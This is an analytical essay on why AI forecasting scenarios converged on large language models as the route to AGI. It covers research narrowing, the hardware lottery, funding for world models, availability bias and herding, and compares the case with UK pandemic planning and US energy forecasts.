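Research papers show what people worked on, which may differ from what they say in a survey. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) measured the thematic diversity of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, using several metrics to check that the result did not depend on the choice of metric. Diversity grew while deep learning was spreading into new areas, then levelled off and perhaps began to fall.

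A simple measure of this kind is the effective number of topics, 1 ÷ Σ*p*², where *p* is each topic's share of the papers. Four topics with a quarter of the papers each give 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4. If one topic grows to 70 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the measure falls to 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. But if the total has also risen from 1,000 papers to 5,000, each small topic has grown from 250 papers to 500. A field can therefore become narrower while more people work on its minority subjects.

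Klinger and colleagues also found that companies concentrated on a narrower set of techniques than universities and public bodies, and that companies' techniques were mostly for language, images and information retrieval. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also had comparatively narrow research profiles. Smaller institutions may therefore have helped keep the field diverse.

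The study appeared in September 2020, only months after GPT-3, so the enthusiasm that followed can't explain the levelling off. The study also can't show how much narrower research became afterwards. Companies have become more important, and in 2025 they produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models, according to a summary of Stanford's AI Index by the United Nations University (UNU). If companies are still the narrower group, the systems that attract the most attention now come almost entirely from the least varied part of the field. The number of models is a poor guide to what academics study, however. AAAI describes formal reasoning as much less fashionable than generative AI but still an area of significant research.

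### How chips favour some methods

Researchers may abandon a good idea because they lack the equipment to make it work. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failed one, which may delay progress for years. Hooker thought the problem would get worse as companies built chips for particular kinds of computation, because unusual ideas would become more expensive to try.

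Suppose a standard method needs 100 units of computation and uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity, while a new one needs only 10 units but uses 2 per cent. The standard method takes 100 ÷ 0.4 = 250 units of chip time, and the new one takes 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500. The new method would cost a laboratory twice as much in chip time, despite needing a tenth of the computation. These figures are invented, but graphics chips do work efficiently on large batches of identical multiplications. Transformers suit these chips because they can process all the words of a passage at once during training.

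*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the hardware lottery argument to generative AI. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Text diffusion models are still language models, so here the lottery favours one language model design over another. World models and large reinforcement-learning agents mostly run on the same chips as language models, so the lottery puts them at little disadvantage. It matters more for brain-like networks that communicate in pulses and for symbolic programs that follow long chains of branching rules.

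Supporters of a weak idea can use this argument to excuse almost any failure by blaming the chips. It is most useful as a reason not to treat a route's poor record as proof that the route is bad.

Existing chips could also help a new method. An undated post, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, points out that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Companies have now built the data centres, so a paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly get enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. If that is right, a new method could mature much faster than the transformer did, and there is less reason to leave one out of a scenario with a near end date. But this applies only to methods that run well on the chips already in those data centres, and only if a leading laboratory is willing to commit to them.

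### Where the money went

In 2026 several well-known researchers raised large sums for other approaches. The figures below come from *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

| Company | Approach | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict the results of actions | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
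| World Labs | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models joined to symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

Together the five companies raised about $3.3 billion. That is a little over 1 per cent of US investment in AI in 2025, which was $285.88 billion according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). It is about 6 per cent of the venture capital that generative AI companies raised worldwide in 2024, which Live Science reports was $56 billion. Both comparisons mix different years, and both larger totals include AI unrelated to language models, but the alternatives' share is clearly small.

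The $3.3 billion may overstate support for other routes to AGI, because some world models are mainly tools for making video or simulated scenes and the label has become fashionable. Alexandre LeBrun, chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding. But the figure leaves out work inside large companies, so it could instead be too low. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have world-model projects, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures.

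A route's share of investment is also a poor estimate of its chance of success. Much of the spending on language models pays for data centres that serve existing customers. When they raised their money, AMI Labs had no plans for revenue and Ineffable had no product. Investors could think both companies might well reach AGI and still put far more money into a business with sales.

Commercial agreements can make profit the measure of AGI. In their critical history of how today's tools came to dominate, Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. By that standard, a laboratory without a product would be no closer to AGI after a major scientific advance. Fletcher and Khan argue against assuming that the present situation was inevitable, and look for "leverage nodes", small decisions that later had large effects. A contract of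 this kind could be one, because it gives a company a reason to improve what it can already sell.

### The arguments for leaving language models

Yann LeCun led AI research at Meta for twelve years before he left to start AMI Labs. He accepts that language models handle sequences of symbols well. But in July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

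Much of what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, and LeCun's own design discards most of the raw detail, so the amount of visual data exaggerates how much there is to learn from it. The stronger part of the argument is that a child can act and see what happens. LeCun wants to pair a system that observes with one that acts, so that each helps train the other. In an early example, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command.

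David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build AI that learns without human examples. His team's AlphaZero learned chess without human games and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Silver hopes the same method will work in almost any domain, though most problems lack the fixed rules and clear winner of a chess game.

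Critics of LeCun reply that a language model may build its own world model. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They found that the network had formed a representation of the board and used it to choose its moves. In a later study, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city contained impossible routes. The publication Transformer reasonably calls the evidence mixed.

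World models, an alternative to language models, are short of training data. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. They will need far more data to improve as much as GPT-3 did, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks, which is so scarce that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. LeCun could therefore be right about how intelligence works and still not be the first to build it.

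Hybrid systems must first show that they can do something a language model can't. Unreasonable Labs says its system proposed a butterfly-wing structure for a material that had to be strong, flexible and light. When the Transformer reporter and her editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though neither was an expert.

### China's several routes

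The narrowing may have been mainly a Western one. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that many senior Chinese scientists doubted that language models alone would lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, compared China's work on language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, thought that scaling could still go a long way but that human-level AI would also need to be embodied in the world.

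Brain emulation, which had almost vanished from Western scenarios, still had institutional support in China. Huang Tiejun, the former head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, named it as one of three paths to general AI, alongside large models trained on data and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The academy has a major stake in brain emulation. Official plans also mention several routes. The Beijing city government's 2023 plan devoted four items to large models and a fifth to "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI.

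Hannas and colleagues then searched the scientific literature for terms related to general AI and language models. They found 78 papers, rejected 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. This is weaker evidence than the statements. The 24 include a survey of how models learn from prompts and a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, both of which are about improving language models. Only three of the titles mention networks that communicate in pulses. The study also has no matching sample of American papers, so it can't show that Chinese research was more varied.

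The authors warned that the United States risked a "monoculture" of language-model research and quoted François Chollet's complaint that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". They thought China's broader programme might give it an advantage if language models fell short. They also argued that language models lacked any real mechanism for reasoning, a claim that the mathematics results of 2026 make hard to maintain.

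Chinese laboratories have since competed strongly with American ones in language models. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Stanford HAI. On the usual scale for such ratings, that 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The small gap suggests that much of China's talent and computing power went into language models. It is compatible with the CSET study, which said that China was pursuing them alongside other routes, but gives no sign that the other programmes have produced a serious competitor. Scenario writers could still have used China's official plans for a story in which another route succeeds with state support.

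### How much wider opinion was than the scenarios

No later scenario with an end date has a route other than language models reaching AGI first, but expert opinion was clearly more varied. Even Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says the field has now returned to an age of research, with bigger computers.

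The AAAI survey makes the gap look larger than it was. In a set of five scenarios that matched its respondents' views, scaling would fall short of AGI in about four. But some doubters probably expected researchers to add new parts to language models, and others may have thought AGI was very far off by any route. The survey did not measure how many doubters expected a different kind of system to reach AGI first. If we guess one in four, that would be 19 per cent of respondents, or about one scenario in five.

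*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reprints a more useful question from a questionnaire given to AI researchers before the language-model era. It asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, with options including large-scale datasets and algorithmic complexity theory. Repeating that question today, and also asking which approach would arrive first, would give scenario writers something close to the probabilities they need.

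The scenarios matched investment more closely than they matched researchers' opinions. If the other routes received between 1 and 6 per cent of the money, five scenarios chosen in proportion to funding would include none of them. Scenario writers were not necessarily following the money, since they and investors may both have been responding to the same progress in language models. By late 2026 that progress had made the investors' choice look better than it did when AAAI ran its survey. Hassabis, whose company is better placed than most to judge, was still not persuaded that all the ideas were in place.

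## Herding and availability as explanations

Two well-studied habits could explain why scenario writers left out routes that many researchers still took seriously. Availability is judging something likely because examples come easily to mind. Herding is adopting a view because others hold it, without independent evidence.

### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often estimate how common or likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to bring to mind.

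In their best-known experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as it came third. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it much easier to search their memory for words beginning with K than for words with K in the middle. In related versions of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

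The result is better supported than the explanation. The Many Labs 3 project found the same bias in about 2,900 people in 2016, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications. But Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, took up an earlier objection that the five letters are unusual. Twelve of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place than in third, so it would be sensible for anyone who knew this, but nothing about K itself, to guess first place.

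Sedlmeier and colleagues then ran three studies in German with a wider range of letters, comparing the first position in a word with the second. In separate tests, people found it easier on average to produce words with a given letter in first position, so availability predicted a bias towards first position for every letter. But the estimates mostly followed the true frequencies, although people overestimated low proportions and underestimated high ones.

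The evidence is weaker for a related claim, held by some psychologists, that people judge by how easy it feels to recall examples rather than by how many they recall. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out failures, can fully explain 200 significant findings in favour of this claim. The only registered replication is consistent with this explanation.

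Other research supports the broader idea that people's expectations depend on what they hear about. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which kills about 15 times as many. With the true death rates held constant, their estimates correlated strongly with the number of deaths reported in each of two newspapers (0.89 and 0.85). Newspapers may print what already worries their readers, so the correlation doesn't prove that coverage caused the mistakes.

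John Carroll tested the effect of imagination more directly in 1978. Before the 1976 presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. They then tended to think the result they had imagined was more likely.

Someone who writes about AI today probably uses a language model at work and reads about new ones every week, but has never seen a brain emulation. Carroll's result suggests that reading a dozen scenarios about language models would make the language-model route seem even more likely, even if they contained no new evidence.

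Availability may also have distorted the older scenarios. Slovic and colleagues describe how scientists who raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research came to regret it, because public discussion made hypothetical dangers seem real. Robin Hanson's book about a society of brain emulations could similarly have made emulation seem more likely than the evidence warranted. If so, part of the narrowing after 2020 corrected that bias.

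The supporting material for the government scenarios covers new architectures, so the other routes were not simply forgotten. Availability better explains why readers might overlook those routes, since they may see only the finished scenarios.

### A fault tree with missing branches

An experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978 shows how an incomplete list can affect its readers. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to show the possible causes of a failure, in this case a car not starting. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

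Some students saw the full tree, while others saw it with three of the six named branches removed. The causes on the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so that category should have grown by the amount the first group had given those causes, but it grew much less. The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | People | Given to "all other problems" | Consistent answer | Share of missing probability recovered |
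|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | – | – |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branches | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | – | – |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branches | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The final column shows the actual rise in "all other problems" as a share of the rise needed to match the group that saw the full tree. For the first group of students with a shortened tree, this is (14.0 − 7.8) ÷ (46.8 − 7.8), or 16 per cent. These students moved most of the remaining probability onto the branches they could still see, raising the battery's share, for example, from 26 to 43 per cent.

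Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics recovered more than twice as much of the missing probability as students who saw the same tree. Still, the mechanics overlooked more than half of it. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 29 mechanics.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start.

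If the students trusted whoever drew the tree, they might reasonably have assumed that anything missing was unimportant. Russo and Kolzow tested this explanation in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* by varying how credible the tree's supposed origin was. They found that credibility did not account for the error and attributed it to availability, made worse by ambiguity about which causes belonged in which category.

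A scenario set that names a few possible futures and leaves other routes in an unstated remainder resembles a shortened fault tree. The OECD team warned that its scenarios do not cover every plausible future, but a similar warning did not help the students much. Suppose a reader would give other routes a 20 per cent chance after seeing a scenario for them. If the reader gave them only 16 to 41 per cent of that after seeing a set without such a scenario, the chance would fall to between 3 and 8 per cent. Those rates come from an experiment about cars and may not apply to AI, but they suggest how large the effect could be.

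The two cases differ in that the students had to distribute 100 failures among the branches, whereas GO-Science did not ask its readers for probabilities. Some scenarios could also include another route without naming it, as the OECD's scenario of rapid progress does. A reader may not know whether a system based on world models belongs in that scenario or outside the set of scenarios, and Russo and Kolzow found this kind of ambiguity harmful.

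The finding about overall risk is also relevant to readers who doubt that language models will reach AGI. If they see no scenario in which anything else does, they may conclude that AGI itself is unlikely. The shortened set of scenarios would then mislead them more than it misleads language model enthusiasts.

### How sensible people can copy a mistake

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a group can settle on a wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons well. They called this an informational cascade. In their model, people choose between two answers one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

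Suppose several people are judging whether language models will be the first route to AGI. Each starts out considering yes and no equally likely, then sees private evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

1. The first person follows their own evidence.
2. The second person does the same. If their evidence contradicts the first person's choice, the two cancel out, and we can assume that the second person still follows their own.
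3. If the first two people agree, the third copies them whatever their own evidence shows. Two signals one way and one the other give odds of (7/3)² ÷ (7/3), or 7 to 3, so the majority answer still has a 70 per cent chance of being right.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have made the same choice either way. The fourth copies as well, and so does everyone after that.

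If the first two people disagree, the next two are in the same position as the first two were. A pair agrees on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on the wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The cascade therefore eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 per cent. If 25 people instead voted on their private evidence without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

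In a cascade, agreement among 25 people is no stronger evidence than agreement between two. After ten people have chosen, there is about a 99 per cent chance that a cascade has begun.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reproduced such cascades in a laboratory in 1997. They randomly chose one of two urns, one holding two kinds of ball in a 2:1 ratio and the other in a 1:2 ratio. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn and then publicly guessed which urn it was, for a cash reward. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave later students reason to copy, and some led students to guess the wrong urn.

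AI forecasters have more information than the students did. They publish their reasoning, argue about it and change their minds. Anyone who works through Cotra's assumptions learns much more than her median date. The cascade model fits people who adopt a forecast without examining the argument for it.

### Signs of copying among AI forecasters

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who gave a date for advanced AI had worked it out independently. Clarke worried that people could treat one another's dates as separate evidence, when the knowledge behind them came from perhaps ten people, and so become overconfident.

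In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where AI risk is often discussed, answered a survey about whose views on AI timelines they relied on. Each could name three people. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Weighting first choices more heavily than second and third choices did not change the broad pattern.

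The answers probably understate how much people copied. Some respondents may have named themselves because an independent view sounds better, and some of the less popular people named may have relied on the most popular ones. One reader of the results admitted that even what felt like their own view owed a lot to Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. But anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents may not represent the forums' users, let alone the people who write scenarios for governments. The survey also asked about dates, not technical routes.

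The people behind the best-known forecasts know one another's work well. Cotra and Davidson produced their models for the same foundation, Open Philanthropy, which also published Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Scott Alexander, who reviewed Cotra's model at length, co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others. Cotra and Kokotajlo both commented on the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues. Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about rapid economic change, also commented on it, so these connections do not imply agreement.

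Sarma and colleagues describe the forecasting field as young, with "few independent models and modelers", and compare it to the early days of climate projection. Single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models. Other researchers have published thoughtful critiques but have not systematically reproduced the results, searched for coding errors or tested different assumptions. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can give them correlated errors.

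Averaging forecasts improves accuracy less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* forecasts is only as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 25 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent forecasts. Adding more forecasters would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

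Engineers face a similar problem with backup systems. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together.

Sarma and colleagues don't always apply their own warning. They describe expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as independent methods, and say that the shared shift towards earlier dates strengthens the signal. They also cite an "independent European policy assessment" with a similar conclusion. But RAND published that assessment too, and the writers had reviewed the same evidence, so it adds a second reading of some value but no new evidence.

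### When agreement is justified

Forecasters who see the same strong evidence should reach similar conclusions even if they don't copy one another. By late 2026 there was a great deal of evidence for the language-model route, all of it public, so much of the agreement probably came from that evidence.

Strong evidence leads people to similar estimates even when they start far apart. Suppose three planners give language models a 20, 40 and 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. If they then see evidence that is thirty times as likely if language models get there first than if another route does, their estimates should rise to 88, 95 and 98 per cent. If the evidence is only twice as likely, their estimates should rise to 33, 57 and 75 per cent, which are no closer together than before. Near-unanimity is therefore more suspicious when the evidence is weak.

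Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is a poor example of herding. The evidence for the language-model route was much weaker then, but he relied mostly on intuition and wrote before the view was common. Herding is a better explanation for people who adopted the view later without much evidence of their own.

A forecast can also help make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a target, and companies knew they would fall behind if they missed it. If confident forecasts about language models attract money and researchers, language models will improve faster and their rivals more slowly. A herd's forecast could therefore come true partly because so many people shared it, so the success of language models doesn't prove that the early forecasters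 judged independently.

### Do separately informed groups agree?

If evidence produced the agreement, groups with different information and social circles should also reach it. Forecasters seem to agree that AGI will arrive sooner than they once thought. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. Both groups had seen ChatGPT, so they could have moved in the same direction without copying each other. They also use different definitions, and the Metaculus one sets a lower bar than many others.

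Researchers agree much less about the route. Most AAAI respondents and many senior Chinese scientists still doubted the language-model route, although both groups had access to the public results. At least until early 2025, this counts against the claim that the evidence was strong enough to convince everyone.

The enthusiasts were not necessarily herding. People inside the leading companies see unreleased models and may have had better evidence. Academics can herd too. A researcher who has spent twenty years on symbolic reasoning, and whose colleagues have done the same, has personal and social reasons to doubt language models.

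Contact between groups doesn't always produce agreement either. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts discussed existential risks for months and still disagreed substantially about AI. In a simple cascade, later participants would have adopted the views of earlier ones. But these participants had to defend their reasons, and they were discussing risk rather than how AI would be built. A scenario team with a deadline may compromise sooner.

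### Did contrary news widen the scenarios?

Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. In the example above, a public report as reliable as one person's private evidence could break the cascade. If the report contradicted the majority, the next person with contrary private evidence would have two signals on each side and could follow their own again.

In November 2024, The Information and other news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller improvements than before. They described OpenAI's next large model, then known as Orion, as a smaller advance over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. These reports provided a natural test of whether scenario writers were responding to evidence. If they were, they should have given other routes somewhat more space afterwards.

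Of the ten works after 2020 coded earlier, four came out before the reports and six after them.

| Largest role for another route | Before the reports | After the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2 | 0 |
| Mentioned | 1 | 3 |
| Variant | 0 | 1 |
| Full | 1 | 2 |

The later works give other routes slightly more attention. Both works that ignored other routes completely came out before the reports, and the only set with a variant came out afterwards. But none of the six describes another route reaching AGI first, and ten hand-picked works are too few to show a trend. The extra attention may also be because several of the later works came from governments and research institutes, which tend to list more uncertainties than individual authors do.

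Some of the news was good for language models. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model two months earlier, and models that worked through problems at length soon made large gains. Someone who weighed all this evidence might have concluded that developers would spend less on pretraining and more on reasoning, without changing their view of language models as a route to advanced AI.

Forecasters change their dates after disappointing news. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as "a decade away". Kokotajlo later moved his estimate for automated coding to an earlier date. These changes show that people were not simply repeating an old number. The assumption that AGI would come through language models survived each change, which suggests that it rested on something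 firmer than a simple cascade, whether good evidence, incentives or the difficulty of describing an alternative.

### Do authors write about routes they consider possible?

A gap between what writers believe and what they put in their scenarios would be a clearer sign of social pressure. Sarma and colleagues consider scaling versus a new approach the central disagreement in their field, but most of their analysis assumes that current investment and scaling will continue. They mention a long period of stagnation, which would change the policy questions a great deal, but say they do not develop it. They also offer advice in case AGI needs a new paradigm, including public investment in a wider range of AI research, but do not describe how that case would unfold.

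Genewein and colleagues, GO-Science and Kokotajlo have likewise accepted that the paradigm could change, without writing a scenario in which a new one reaches AGI first. Herding is only one explanation for such omissions. These authors mostly describe the possibility without giving it a numerical probability, and a writer who privately gives it a 3 per cent chance could reasonably leave it out of a set of five scenarios. A new paradigm is also hard to describe before anyone has invented it. That is a weaker reason to omit world models and hybrid systems, whose supporters have published detailed designs. The short planning horizon also explains some of the omissions.

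Concern for reputation could produce the same pattern even if nobody's beliefs changed. An official whose scenario about language models turns out to be wrong will have made the same mistake as most other experts, while one who wrote about brain-like chips may have to explain the choice alone. That risk would lead a cautious official to leave out the unusual scenario, even after judging it worth including.

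Planning offices could test which explanation applies by having each member of a scenario team privately list the routes to AGI, with a probability for each, before the first meeting. If many members gave a route a substantial probability but the finished scenarios left it out, the team must have dropped it along the way, and its meeting records might show why. If hardly anyone had listed the route, availability would be a more likely explanation. The team could then show everyone a fuller list and ask for new probabilities, much as Fischhoff and his colleagues compared people who saw the full fault tree with people who saw only part of it.

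## What narrow scenario sets cost in other fields

Nobody can yet measure the harm from leaving a route out of AI scenarios, because most of the years those scenarios describe are still to come. Pandemic planners and energy forecasters also worked from narrow views of the future, and the results in their fields are already known.

### A country prepared for influenza

In 2019, people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that England's deputy chief medical officer called the UK an "international exemplar" even after Covid-19 arrived. Hallett (2024), who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

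British risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease, each meant as a plausible worst case.

| Assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The health department based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, in which a coronavirus killed 774 people worldwide and nobody in the UK. Its expert advisers had called a similar outbreak likely, but said they could not estimate the chance or impact of anything beyond that. Covid-19, another coronavirus disease, had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023. It fell between the two scenarios, and officials had no plan for that kind of disease on such a scale.

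Officials had reasons for keeping the list short. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the assessments, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to write multiple pandemic scenarios. The system relied on adapting existing capabilities to whatever happened. Hallett agrees that influenza was and still is the greatest predictable risk of this kind. But several of the capabilities officials expected to adapt existed only on a small scale.

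Testing and contact tracing were the clearest failures. Public Health England used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases, and it had never planned to test or trace the whole population. The health department had paused its work on East Asian methods of quarantine to save staff time. Ministers had no framework for weighing the costs and benefits of border controls. The national pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, assumed that a new virus would spread whatever the government did. Ministers abandoned it and, on 23 March 2020, announced a lockdown that nobody had planned.

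Some preparations did carry over. The health department's most senior official said protective equipment never ran out nationally, though some places ran short. A programme for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases had worked well but had only eight beds for patients with airborne infections. The UK had also put nine studies on standby before the pandemic, and it started medical research quickly. But its much-admired national infection survey had to start from scratch.

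South Korea and Taiwan did better at first. South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015. It then added isolation beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. In February 2016, British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak of 50 cases and drew up 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the briefing nor the comparison.

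It is hard to say how much of the loss came from having too few scenarios. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry that assuming the virus would inevitably spread was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, but his point is a good one, because a coronavirus plan that made the same assumption would also have lacked mass testing. The UK wasn't ready for severe influenza either. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal in 2016 with more than 950 participants, found the country's plans and capabilities insufficient.

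Hallett says only that better preparation might have avoided some of the cost, and accepts that nobody could reasonably have expected full readiness for an unknown disease on this scale. But even a small saving would have been worth a lot, because the government expects to spend more than £376 billion as a result of the pandemic. If planners had seen a 10 per cent chance of such a pandemic, and preparing for it would have cut that spending by 1 per cent, they could have justified spending up to £376 million under the rule for weighing preparation against its cost. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed about £3.8 million to the nine standby studies.

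### Energy forecasts with the same assumption

The error in US energy forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s is easy to measure because many of them ended in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares their figures for that year with the energy the country actually used, about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules).

| Forecast | Published | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Overestimate |
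|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| US government | 1972 | 201 | 95% |
| US government, revised | 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% |

The 1972 forecast assumed growth of 3.6 per cent a year, which multiplies energy use by about 2.7 over 28 years. Growth of about 1.2 per cent a year from the same starting point would have given the right answer.

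Forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep rising in step with the economy, as it had for decades. Then Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973, and Americans began to use energy more efficiently. In 1979, Hudson and Jorgenson assumed roughly the right oil and electricity prices for 2000 but still overestimated energy use by more than 60 per cent, because they misjudged how people and technology would respond. Comparing dozens of forecasts did not expose this problem, because almost all of them were too high.

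One well-known exception was Amory Lovins, who argued in 1976 that the United States could manage with much less energy. His figure for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right, although he expected no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country used. In a survey of nearly 200 energy experts, those who favoured growth and nuclear power, whose plans his study challenged, gave it the lowest possible grade for quality, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus. Both groups thought it had been very influential.

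High forecasts of electricity demand helped justify nuclear power stations that the United States did not need. Craig and colleagues say the Atomic Energy Commission designed its 1962 forecast to sell nuclear plants. Utilities subsidised early orders, often with government help. After the oil shocks, growth in electricity demand fell to a few per cent a year, nuclear plants did not get cheaper, and by the 1980s new orders had stopped. Craig and colleagues do not estimate the loss, and narrow forecasting can have caused only part of it. An agency that wanted to sell reactors might have ignored a lower forecast, and the plants would have been expensive even if demand had grown as forecast.

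State analysts in California used a different method and correctly predicted, earlier, that growth in electricity use would slow. By the late 1970s nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had an air conditioner, so the analysts reasoned that this source of demand could not keep growing quickly. The state wrote efficiency standards into law, and utilities cancelled orders for many of the power plants they had expected to build.

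### Combinations that climate scenarios left out

Climate researchers have taken more care to explore different futures. Craig and colleagues noted in 2002 that the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) covered a large range. But a set can include both high and low emissions and still leave out important ways of reaching them. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) identified internally consistent combinations that the IPCC's set had omitted.

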